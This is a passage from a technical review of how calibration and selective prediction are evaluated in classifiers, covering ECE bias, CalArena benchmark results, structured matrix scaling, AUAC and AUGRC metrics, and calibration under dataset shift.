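ECE does not measure refinement error. Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 but is right 80% of the time. The table compares a sensible correction with one that outputs the class frequencies for every input.

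| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 0.9 for the predicted class | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Corrected to 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always 0.5 for each class | 0 | 0.50 |

Both corrections bring ECE to zero, but the second does so with a constant prediction that discards all the information in the classifier's outputs. Berta and colleagues use the same kind of prediction to argue against judging corrections by calibration error alone. They prefer the Brier score to log loss because log loss becomes infinite when a method gives zero probability to the correct class.

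The Brier score depends on the probabilities of all the classes, so a deployer who uses only the top probability might prefer a different method from the one that ranks first.

### The noise floor of ECE

The bias from estimating ECE on a finite sample is worst for the best-calibrated models. Consider a perfectly calibrated model tested on $n$ cases in $M$ equally filled bins. By chance alone, the accuracy in bin $m$ differs from its confidence $p_m$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)M/n}$. ECE averages the absolute sizes of these gaps. For a normally distributed error, the average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, which gives

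$$\mathbb E[\text{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2M}{\pi n}}\;\cdot\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)}$$

With 15 bins and $p(1-p)=0.09$ in each, as at a confidence of 0.9, the expected ECE is about 2.9% for 1,000 test cases, 0.9% for 10,000 and 0.4% for 50,000.

This floor adds less to the score as the true error grows, so subtracting it from every score would not help. Suppose a second model is off by half a percentage point in every bin. With 10,000 cases, its expected ECE is 1.01%, compared with 0.93% for the perfect model. The real difference of 0.5 points has shrunk to less than 0.1, while the perfect model's ECE varies by about 0.18 points (one standard deviation) from one test set to another. A ranking based on such differences would be mostly chance. For a model that is off by two points in every bin, the expected ECE is 2.04%, a bias of only 0.04 points.

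*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating models with known true calibration error and the same distribution of confidences as real networks. One perfectly calibrated model, based on a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, still had a clearly positive average estimated calibration error over a million simulated test sets of 200 cases each.

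They then checked whether the bias leads to bad decisions. For each of ten networks, they used the binned error to choose between temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Only three of the ten choices matched those based on their best estimate of the true error. Seven matched when they used their own estimator, which fills bins equally and adjusts the number of bins to the data. The choices for both ImageNet networks still differed.

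Using fewer bins reduces the noise but creates another error, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same wide bin cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) proves upper bounds on the total bias and derives the number of bins that minimizes them. The simulations by Roelofs and colleagues also show that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set.

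The noise floor also depends on the model's accuracy. For 10,000 cases, the floor rises from 0.9% to 1.4% when confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that, as a result, the number of bins determined whether ECE appeared to rise or fall with classification error in a family of ResNets.

More recent evidence is less discouraging about rankings. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) took 176 two-class tabular classifiers from *CalArena* and drew new labels from known probabilities, so that they could calculate each true calibration error. The median was 0.012, close to the noise floor for a test set of 10,000. Most estimators that, like ECE, fit and evaluate the correction on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Yet such estimators ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset better than the paper's new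 estimator did. A bias that affects all models about equally need not change their order, so rankings are most at risk when the models differ in accuracy or their calibration errors are very close.

### Win rates and absolute gains

A method's win rate in *CalArena* is the share of competing methods it beats, averaged over the experiments. No calibration counts as a competing method. On classical two-class tabular tasks, the best win rate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no calibration. On image tasks with several classes, structured matrix scaling reached nearly 0.95, while no calibration was below 0.2.

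A tiny win counts as much as a large one, so the table gives the average reduction in Brier score for temperature scaling and for the method with the largest gain.

| Benchmark | Experiments | Method with the largest gain | Its gain | Gain from temperature scaling |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Two-class tabular, classical models | 832 | Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0024 |
| Two-class tabular, newer models | 314 | Quadratic scaling | 0.0025 | 0.0014 |
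| Two-class images | 13 | Venn-Abers | 0.0348 | 0.0281 |
| Multiclass tabular, classical models | 520 | CatBoost | 0.0065 | 0.0041 |
| Multiclass tabular, newer models | 84 | Spline calibration | 0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Multiclass images | 20 | Structured matrix scaling | 0.0517 | 0.0409 |
| ImageNet | 8 | Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.0042 | 0.0032 |

Temperature scaling multiplies the logit by a single number, and quadratic scaling also adds a squared term and a constant. Venn-Abers calibration builds on isotonic regression, spline calibration fits a smooth curve, and CatBoost is a general-purpose learner based on decision trees.

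The gains are about ten times as large on the first two image benchmarks as on tabular data. For both two-class tabular benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval of the best gain includes zero. Quadratic scaling still had a win rate above 0.7 on the newer models, but it usually won by very little. On newer multiclass tabular models, calibration barely helped, and temperature scaling made the average score slightly worse.

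Average gain and win frequency can also rank methods differently. On classical multiclass tabular tasks, CatBoost had a slightly larger average gain than structured matrix scaling (0.0065 against 0.0063), but structured matrix scaling won more often, so CatBoost's average must have depended more on large gains in some experiments.

A small Brier gain can correspond to a noticeable change in the probabilities, because the score squares the gap. In the two-class example above, removing a ten-point gap lowered the Brier score by 0.02, and removing a three-point gap would lower it by about 0.002. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0032 and ECE by 3.2 percentage points.

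Temperature scaling achieved between 56% and 81% of the largest gain on every benchmark except the newer multiclass tabular one. It is a reasonable first choice for a deployer with little held-out data because it fits only one parameter. The remaining gain may justify a more flexible method when there are several classes and enough data.

### How structured matrix scaling avoids overfitting

Temperature scaling treats all classes alike, so it can't correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. Matrix scaling can correct this because it replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz+b$ before the softmax. The diagonal entries of $W$ rescale each class separately. The off-diagonal entries let the logit for one class affect the probability of another, for example by raising the probability of "cat" when the logit for "dog" is high. If the logits within each class follow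 a normal distribution with the same covariance for all classes, some choice of $W$ and $b$ gives exactly calibrated probabilities.

This flexibility requires $k(k+1)$ parameters for $k$ classes, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100. As noted earlier, Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling overfitted badly on that dataset. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, kept the same form but changed how they fit it. They first apply temperature scaling, which brings the logits of more and less confident networks to a common scale. Then they write

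$$W=I+\text{diag}(v)+M,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ has zeros on its diagonal. With $v$, $M$ and $b$ all at zero, the result is ordinary temperature scaling. The fit minimizes cross-entropy on the $n$ held-out cases plus a penalty on each group of parameters:

$$\lambda_v\frac{k^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lVert v\rVert^2+\lambda_b\frac{k^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lVert b\rVert^2+\lambda_M\frac{\big(k(k-1)\big)^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lVert M\rVert^2$$

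The constants $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ set the strength of the penalties. If all three are 1, then with 100 classes and 5,000 cases the penalty weight is 0.02 on $v$ and $b$ and 1.98 on $M$, so the interactions between classes stay close to zero unless the data strongly support them. With 50,000 cases, all the penalties would be ten times weaker. The method therefore behaves like temperature scaling when data are scarce and like full matrix scaling when they are plentiful.

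These penalties make a large difference. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, structured matrix scaling lowered log loss by 0.608, while matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 35.4. Dirichlet calibration, which penalizes the same kind of matrix less suitably, raised it by 0.40. In *CalArena*'s multiclass image benchmark, unpenalized matrix scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.101 on average. The failure that Guo and colleagues observed therefore came from how they fitted the matrix rather than from its form.

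How much the method adds to temperature scaling depends on the network. Temperature scaling alone had already lowered the ResNet's log loss by 0.602, so the method's extra flexibility contributed almost nothing. For the much smaller LeNet, the method increased the reduction in log loss from 0.134 to 0.273.

Structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy on the multiclass image benchmark by 0.83 percentage points on average, which temperature scaling can't do. This is compatible with the rule that no correction can reduce refinement error. If a network consistently gives one class too little probability, correcting this can change which class gets the highest probability, even though the correction adds no new information about the image.

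The same four researchers developed structured matrix scaling and *CalArena*. They had searched for good default penalties for the method on 33 of the 65 datasets in the classical multiclass tabular benchmark, so its win on that benchmark is weaker evidence than its larger win on images, which were not used in the search.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, which made it too slow to run. The winner of almost every comparison was ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes three probability vectors:

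$$w_1\,p(T)+w_2\,p+w_3\,\tfrac1K$$

Here $p(T)$ is the temperature-scaled vector, $p$ is the original one, and $1/K$ gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability. The three weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The method with a win rate of almost 1.0 on Brier score improved that score by only 0.0010 more than temperature scaling did. It also reduced ECE by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for temperature scaling. But temperature scaling did better on log loss, which is also a proper score, with a gain of 0.040 against 0.026, so which method is better depends on the score used.

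Structured vector scaling, which omits interactions between classes, improved the Brier score by 0.0033, almost the same as temperature scaling. Its unpenalized counterpart gave no improvement. Regularization still matters with 1,000 classes, but these eight experiments can't show whether modelling interactions between classes would help.

### Why binning does well on ECE

On the classical two-class tabular benchmark, histogram binning with equally filled bins reduced ECE the most of all 19 methods, by 2.4 points. It also had the worst Brier score, 0.0044 higher than with no calibration. Quadratic scaling had the best Brier score but ranked thirteenth on ECE.

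One reason is that ECE compares confidence with accuracy in bins, and histogram binning corrects the probabilities in much the same way. Histogram binning also reduces the probabilities to a few distinct values, ten in *CalArena*, which can fill at most ten of the 15 bins used to calculate ECE. Filling fewer bins lowers the noise floor, even if calibration is no better. With ten equally filled bins instead of 15, the floor is about 18% lower.

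The other reason is that ECE doesn't measure the information histogram binning discards. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a true probability of 0.82 and the other half 0.98. Histogram binning assigns all of them 0.90, which is calibrated. But the two-class Brier score rises from 0.167 to 0.180 because the method no longer separates the two halves. A user who wants to send the riskier cases to a person can't tell which they are.

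On ImageNet, the same method lowered ECE by 2.8 points and accuracy by 73.7 points. The likely cause is that the method calibrates each class separately, against all the others combined. With ten equally filled bins, the top bin for "goldfish" holds 10% of all images, but only about 0.1% of images show a goldfish, so even the images most likely to show one get a goldfish probability of at most about 1%. An average image falls in the top bin for about 100 classes, which all get similar probabilities.

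Smooth methods avoid most of this loss. Centred isotonic regression, which replaces the flat steps of isotonic regression with sloping lines, had a better Brier score than the standard version on five of the seven benchmarks.

### Contradictory metrics in regression

Metrics conflict even more when a model predicts a number, such as a house price, and gives its uncertainty as a standard deviation. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) trained deep ensembles on 16 real datasets and applied four recalibration methods to each. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved by more than 3% while another worsened by more than 3%. A researcher could therefore make almost any of these recalibrations look successful by choosing which metric to report.

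Because nobody knows the true uncertainty in real data, Wibbeke and colleagues also simulated calibrated predictions and then deliberately damaged them. They recommend the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which detected the damage more consistently than most of the other metrics. It groups predictions into $B$ bins by their stated standard deviation and compares this with the actual error:

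$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}$$

RMV is the square root of the average stated variance in a bin, and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error.

The case for ENCE over proper scores is weaker than these tests suggest. One test reduced every stated standard deviation by 10%, and most proper scores failed to detect this. For normally distributed errors, the reduction raises the expected continuous ranked probability score, a proper score, by only about 0.3%. That is far below the 3% threshold because most of the score reflects errors that no forecaster could avoid. ENCE excludes this unavoidable part, so the same reduction gives an ENCE of about 0.11. But noise alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model an ENCE of about 0.056 with 100 cases per bin.

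Another test multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and several proper scores improved. The simulated predictions were true values plus random noise, so the multiplication also shrank the noise. Where the noise was large relative to the target, this may have made the predictions more accurate. The study shows convincingly that calibration metrics conflict, but it doesn't establish that proper scores are at fault.

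### Where calibration is saturated

Two-class tabular classification comes closest to meeting both conditions for saturation. On the classical models, the best methods were barely distinguishable from one another or from no calibration. The median true calibration error of 0.012 in *V-ECE* suggests that many of these classifiers had little calibration error to correct. The same may be true of the newer multiclass tabular models, since no method gained more than 0.0003 on average, but that benchmark has only eight datasets and nobody has measured the true errors.

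Multiclass image classification is not saturated. The uncalibrated networks were clearly worse than the corrected ones, and the choice of correction changed the average Brier score by more than temperature scaling improved it. There were only 20 experiments, some on old networks such as LeNet, so the size of the advantage for a current network is uncertain.

On ImageNet, simple corrections remove much of the error, but the two networks tested by Hekler and colleagues still had ECEs of about 2% after temperature scaling, well above the noise floor of roughly 0.4% for 50,000 images. In *CalArena*, ensemble temperature scaling reduced ECE further than temperature scaling alone. How much calibration error remains across all 1,000 class probabilities is unknown.

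## How far selective prediction is from perfect

Calibration has a known best score, an ECE of 0, but the best possible AUAC depends on the network's accuracy, so a value such as 0.91 means little on its own. Mucsányi and colleagues called selective prediction saturated on ImageNet because most of their methods had AUACs within 0.03 of one another. To judge that claim, we need to compare those AUACs with the scores the same network would get from random and from perfect rejection.

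### The range between random and perfect rejection

Suppose a network has accuracy $a$. If it declines cases at random, its accuracy on the rest stays at $a$ at every coverage, so its AUAC is $a$. If it declines every wrong prediction before any right one, its accuracy is 1 until coverage reaches $a$. Beyond that point it answers all of its correct cases and some wrong ones, so its accuracy at coverage $c$ is $a/c$. The area under this curve is

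$$\int_0^a 1\,dc+\int_a^1\frac{a}{c}\,dc=a-a\ln a=a(1-\ln a)$$

The ResNet-50 baseline has an accuracy of 0.785, so its bounds are the 0.785 and about 0.975 given earlier. A score of 0.91 is about two-thirds of the way from the lower bound to the upper.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use the share of this distance that remains as a score in its own right:

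$$\text{remaining share}=\frac{a(1-\ln a)-\text{AUAC}}{-a\ln a}$$

The remaining share is 0% for perfect rejection and 100% for random rejection. It depends on the network's accuracy, so it differs between methods. At an AUAC of 0.91, it is 34% for a network with the baseline's accuracy, 28% for one with an accuracy of 0.76, and 38% for one with an accuracy of 0.80. All the methods except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, so most were closer to perfect than these figures suggest. At an AUAC of 0.94 and the baseline's accuracy, the remaining share would be 18%.

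A method can have an AUAC near 1 and still fall similarly short of perfect rejection. On CIFAR-10, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.99. For a network with 95% accuracy, random rejection gives 0.95 and perfect rejection gives 0.9987, so a score of 0.99 leaves 18% of the gap between them.

The same calculation helps to explain the close scores that Lafage and colleagues obtained on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

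| Method | Accuracy | AUAC | Perfect AUAC | Remaining share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network | 0.807 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 17% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 0.822 | 0.956 | 0.983 | 17% |
| Packed ensemble | 0.792 | 0.945 | 0.977 | 17% |
| MIMO | 0.806 | 0.952 | 0.980 | 16% |

The four methods are almost equally good at ranking their correct predictions above their incorrect ones. About 0.005 of the deep ensemble's 0.006 advantage over the single network comes from its higher accuracy, and little comes from better ranking.

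However, different corrections for accuracy can rank the same methods differently. Mucsányi and colleagues also scored their ImageNet methods with two other adjusted versions of AUAC, and the two produced quite different rankings.

### Why perfect rejection may be impossible

Reaching the perfect curve would require a score that identifies every mistake in advance. If two labels are equally plausible for an image, no score can predict whether the network's choice will match the recorded one.

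Suppose the baseline is certain to be right on 57% of images and has an even chance on the other 43%. Its accuracy is still 0.785. The best possible ranking puts all the certain cases first, and its AUAC is

$$0.785+0.285\ln\frac{1}{0.57}\approx 0.945$$

In this extreme case, a score of 0.94 would be almost at the ceiling, although the formula for perfect rejection gives 0.975. The same scores could therefore reflect saturation or stagnation, depending on how many mistakes are unpredictable. When that number is unknown, stagnation is the better description. The example is not an estimate for ImageNet.

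### What makes up the gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analysed the distance from the perfect curve at each coverage. Let $\text{acc}^*(c)$ be the perfect curve, $\text{acc}(c)$ the actual one, and $\text{acc}_\eta(c)$ the curve from ranking cases by their true chance of being right. The first step of their proof separates two parts:

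$$\text{acc}^*(c)-\text{acc}(c)=\underbrace{\text{acc}^*(c)-\text{acc}_\eta(c)}_{\text{unpredictable mistakes}}+\underbrace{\text{acc}_\eta(c)-\text{acc}(c)}_{\text{ranking error}}$$

In the example above, a method with an AUAC of 0.91 has a total gap of 0.065. Unpredictable mistakes account for 0.030 of the gap and ranking error for 0.035. A better uncertainty score for the same predictions could reduce only the ranking error.

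Rabanser and Papernot then bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap}(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

Bayes noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases. Approximation error arises where the model differs from that classifier, and ranking error is the second part of the equation above. The statistical term covers the noise from a finite test set and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The last term covers imperfect training and dataset shift.

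The bound needs a correction because its approximation term compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, which are different quantities. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1, and the model always predicts class 1. At 20% coverage its accuracy is 0.3 and the gap is 0.7, but the bound's first three terms are 0.3, 0 and 0. The bound is repaired if the approximation term is replaced with how much more accurate the best classifier would be than the model, which is 0.4 in this example.

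After this correction, however, the noise and approximation terms add up to the whole error rate on accepted cases, which is at least as large as the gap. The five terms are a useful list of causes, but they are not shares of the gap.

Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause at a time. To study approximation error, they fitted models of different capacity to two interleaving crescents of points, then compared a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on two image datasets. Larger models had smaller gaps. To study label noise, they made the crescents overlap and, on versions of CIFAR with several human labels per image, selected the images on which annotators disagreed most. More noise lowered the accuracy-coverage curve.

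The evidence on capacity is weaker than it looks, because a more accurate model has a smaller gap even if it ranks its predictions no better. In the test of two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy rose from 59.6% for the smaller model to 74.5% for the larger, and the area of the gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082. But the area of the gap under random rejection, $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is accuracy, also fell, from 0.308 to 0.219. The measured gap was 35% of that area for the smaller model and 37% for the larger, so the larger model was no better at ranking its predictions.

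One experiment on ranking error compared four scores on the same types of network. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain labels during training, reduced the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. The last two methods can also change accuracy, so the comparison does not fully isolate ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test that a deployer could run, which is to train a small additional network to predict the model's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts mistakes better than the model's own confidence does, the ranking can improve. On CIFAR-10 the additional network gained little, but on CIFAR-100 it clearly beat both ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, since a different network or more data might succeed.

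### Why recalibration often leaves rejection unchanged

Selective prediction uses only the order of the confidences. If a calibration function preserves that order, the most confident 80% of cases are the same before and after calibration. The same is true at every other coverage, so AUROC and AUAC cannot change, however much ECE improves.

This holds only for strictly increasing functions. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can give many cases the same confidence, so Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective prediction.

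When there are more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of images ranked by confidence. Two images change places only at isolated temperatures, but they stay in their new order until the next such temperature, so a large change in temperature can reorder many pairs. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect is small because these temperatures are isolated, but their argument doesn't account for pairs staying reordered between them.

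Cattelan and Silva found a large effect for EfficientNet-V2-XL, which Galil and colleagues had found could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Its remaining share was 44% without temperature scaling, 35% with the usual temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy, and 20% with a temperature chosen to maximize AUAC. Temperature scaling can therefore improve a poor ranking, but the temperature that gives the best probabilities may not give the best ranking.

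### Repairing the confidence score after training

Cattelan and Silva tested more than twenty such repairs on 84 published ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. The best repair on average doesn't use softmax probabilities at all. It subtracts the average logit $\mu$ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result as the confidence:

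$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\max_k z_k-\mu}{\left(\sum_k|z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The user chooses $p$ on held-out data, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough for near-optimal results on ImageNet. A large $p$ makes the denominator depend mostly on the largest logits, so the hundreds of small, unreliable ones have little influence. The predicted classes stay the same.

This repair reduced the remaining share of EfficientNet-V2-XL from 44% to 17%. It improved 58 of the 84 classifiers by at least one percentage point. On the other 26, ordinary softmax confidence was already about as good as any alternative. One of these was VGG16, an older and less accurate network, with a remaining share of 18%. Dividing by the size of the logits is essential, since using the largest raw logit increased the remaining share of EfficientNet-V2-XL to 77%.

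The networks that benefited tended to be underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspect, but did not establish, that the cause is training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to the others.

After the repair, the classifiers ranked almost the same by AUAC as by accuracy. Much of the difference that Galil and colleagues had found between networks therefore came from a fault in the confidence score, which a deployer could correct without retraining. For the same reason, a benchmark of uncertainty methods should include a tuned baseline. Otherwise, a compute-heavy method may get credit for correcting a problem that one parameter could fix.

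On EfficientNet-V2-XL, six confidence formulas had remaining shares of about 17% after tuning. This agreement could mean that the rest of the mistakes are unpredictable. It could also mean that the logits lack the information needed to identify them, which would be stagnation.

### How much weight confident mistakes should have

AUAC is especially sensitive to mistakes near the top of the confidence ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to the way it averages error rates. With $N$ cases in order of confidence, a mistake in position $i$ raises the error rate at every coverage from $i/N$ upwards. It lowers AUAC by

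$$\frac1N\sum_{k=i}^{N}\frac1k\approx\frac1N\ln\frac{N}{i}$$

When 10,000 cases are ranked by confidence, a mistake on the top-ranked case adds about fourteen times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve as a mistake in the middle of the ranking. About three-quarters of the top-ranked mistake's contribution comes from coverages below 10%, where few deployers would run a system.

As a result, two rankings with the same accuracy and AUROC can have very different AUACs. Suppose a model makes two mistakes in ten predictions. If the mistakes rank first and last by confidence, the AUAC is 0.70. If they rank fifth and sixth, it is 0.85. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5.

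Traub and colleagues propose replacing the error rate among accepted cases with the number of accepted mistakes divided by all cases, including the declined ones. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), for which lower is better:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

The AUGRC is the probability that, of two randomly drawn cases, the first is a mistake and has the higher confidence. Improving either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves the AUGRC. A mistake ranked first by confidence adds only twice as much to the AUGRC as one ranked in the middle, and the two rankings of ten predictions have the same AUGRC.

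They compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AUAC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six. The rankings were stable across 500 resamplings of the test images, so the changes aren't due to which images happened to be in the test set.

In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a network trained with an option to abstain had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than MC dropout, but a worse AUAC. Only a few of the network's 446 mistakes, all among its most confident, caused the worse AUAC. The images in those cases were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a method's AUAC can fall because it made a reasonable prediction on an image with the wrong label.

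Traub and colleagues agree that the error rate among accepted cases is the right quantity at a fixed threshold, for example when telling a patient how reliable an accepted diagnosis is. They object to averaging it over all thresholds. AUGRC is also limited because it averages over coverages that a particular deployer may never use, and they suggest restricting the area to the relevant range.

Researchers have only partly adopted the proposal. Rabanser and Papernot discussed AUGRC but measured their gap with the older area. A 2026 study of confident mistakes also used the older area as its main score and AUGRC as a secondary one.

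### Catching confident mistakes

That study, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), looked for signs of error that softmax confidence misses. A network such as ViT-B/16 represents an image with 768 features before its output layer, and softmax confidence reduces them to one number. Many small changes in the features leave that number unchanged, so an image can be unusual for its predicted class without lowering the confidence.

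Their method, CANARY, requires no retraining. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, because confidence already reflects much of the information there about the classes. For a new image, it measures the distance between the remaining features and those of training images from the predicted class, using the 100th-nearest one. It then converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, where higher values indicate a more typical or more confident case, and combines them:

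$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes from ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.95 for networks with good softmax confidence to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, so confidence always had the larger influence.

Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. They measured the gap to a perfect AUAC, and CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 comparisons. The improvements were small, and the three losses were within random variation. The table gives averages over the 77 sets for three of the networks.

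| Network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Reduction in gap to perfect AUAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 11% |

The gains were largest where softmax confidence was weakest. This was also true of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. AUROC rose by 0.0008 for the version with better softmax confidence and by 0.0042 for the other.

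The comparison covered 19 existing scores, but not Cattelan and Silva's normalized logits or a temperature tuned for ranking. Some of the gain on EfficientNet-B4 might therefore be achievable with the logits alone, without storing training features. The main evaluation metrics also average over all coverages, so they don't show how many mistakes remain above a high confidence threshold, which is the problem that motivated the method.

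CANARY cannot detect a mistake if every feature it measures looks typical of the wrong class. Its gains on strong networks are small, which is consistent with unpredictable mistakes limiting selective prediction, but this shows only that this kind of feature distance adds little.

### Comparing methods at a required accuracy

A deployer usually chooses one threshold, so a single point on the curve may matter more than the area under it. For example, two hypothetical methods could both have 80% accuracy. Method X makes no mistakes on its most confident 47% of cases, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the rest. Method Y is 95% accurate on its most confident 80% of cases, with the mistakes spread evenly among them, but only 20% accurate on the rest.

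| Score | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUAC | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 84% | 95% |
| Largest coverage with 95% accuracy | 54% | 80% |
| Largest coverage with 99% accuracy | 48% | 0% |

X and Y have the same AUAC, but someone who must answer 80% of cases should choose Y, while someone who needs 99% accuracy can use only X. Y has the better AUGRC, so choosing by that metric would give the second person the wrong method.

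Real networks differ in the same way. Cattelan and Silva measured the share of ImageNet images that each of three networks could classify with an error rate of 2%. The share was 61.9% for ViT-L/16-384 and 36.2% for ViT-B/32-SAM, while EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach that error rate at any coverage. After the repair to its confidence score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could classify 55.3%, overtaking ViT-B/32-SAM.

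Choosing a score by its overall ranking quality can also be a mistake when coverage is fixed. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They scored each connected region by its chance of failure, meaning that it doesn't overlap any real object of the predicted class. In one comparison, the score with the higher AUROC (0.8420 against 0.8375) had a higher failure rate among the 90% of regions it kept (24.7% against 24.5%). The difference is small, and part of it may come from weighting, because the AUROC pooled all regions while the failure rate gave each image equal weight.

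A deployer can avoid relying on either kind of average by fixing the required accuracy or coverage, then choosing a threshold that meets it on one set of labelled cases and checking that threshold on another. The check needs enough accepted cases to measure the error rate precisely. With 1,000 accepted cases and a true error rate of 2%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 1.5% or 2.5%.

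## Calibration and error detection when the data change

A threshold checked on labelled cases is reliable only if later cases resemble them. They often don't, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. Most of the results so far come from test images much like the training images, so they don't show how the same methods behave after a shift.

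### The 2019 benchmark

For years, researchers mostly tested calibration on unshifted data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison under shift. They compared ordinary networks against temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights. Their data included photographs, handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements.

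The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests use 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. The table gives the quartiles of ECE across the resulting 80 versions of each test set.

| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
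| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | MC dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped less as the distortion became more damaging. On ImageNet, its ECE was 46% below the single network's at the lower quartile but only 21% below it at the upper quartile. The ensemble stayed much better calibrated. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's extra capacity doesn't explain its advantage.

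Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in the advertising data by replacing some of the categorical values with random ones. On these data, temperature scaling worsened the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391.

Results on simple data were also a poor predictor of results on harder data. Variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits but was difficult to get working on ImageNet. Better calibration on unshifted data usually did not carry over to shifted data either. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that a growing number of studies examine calibration under shift, but that most use only artificial corruptions.

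### Nineteen methods on corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues ran this kind of test at five levels of severity. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 78.5% to below 25% at the highest level, but correctness AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis.

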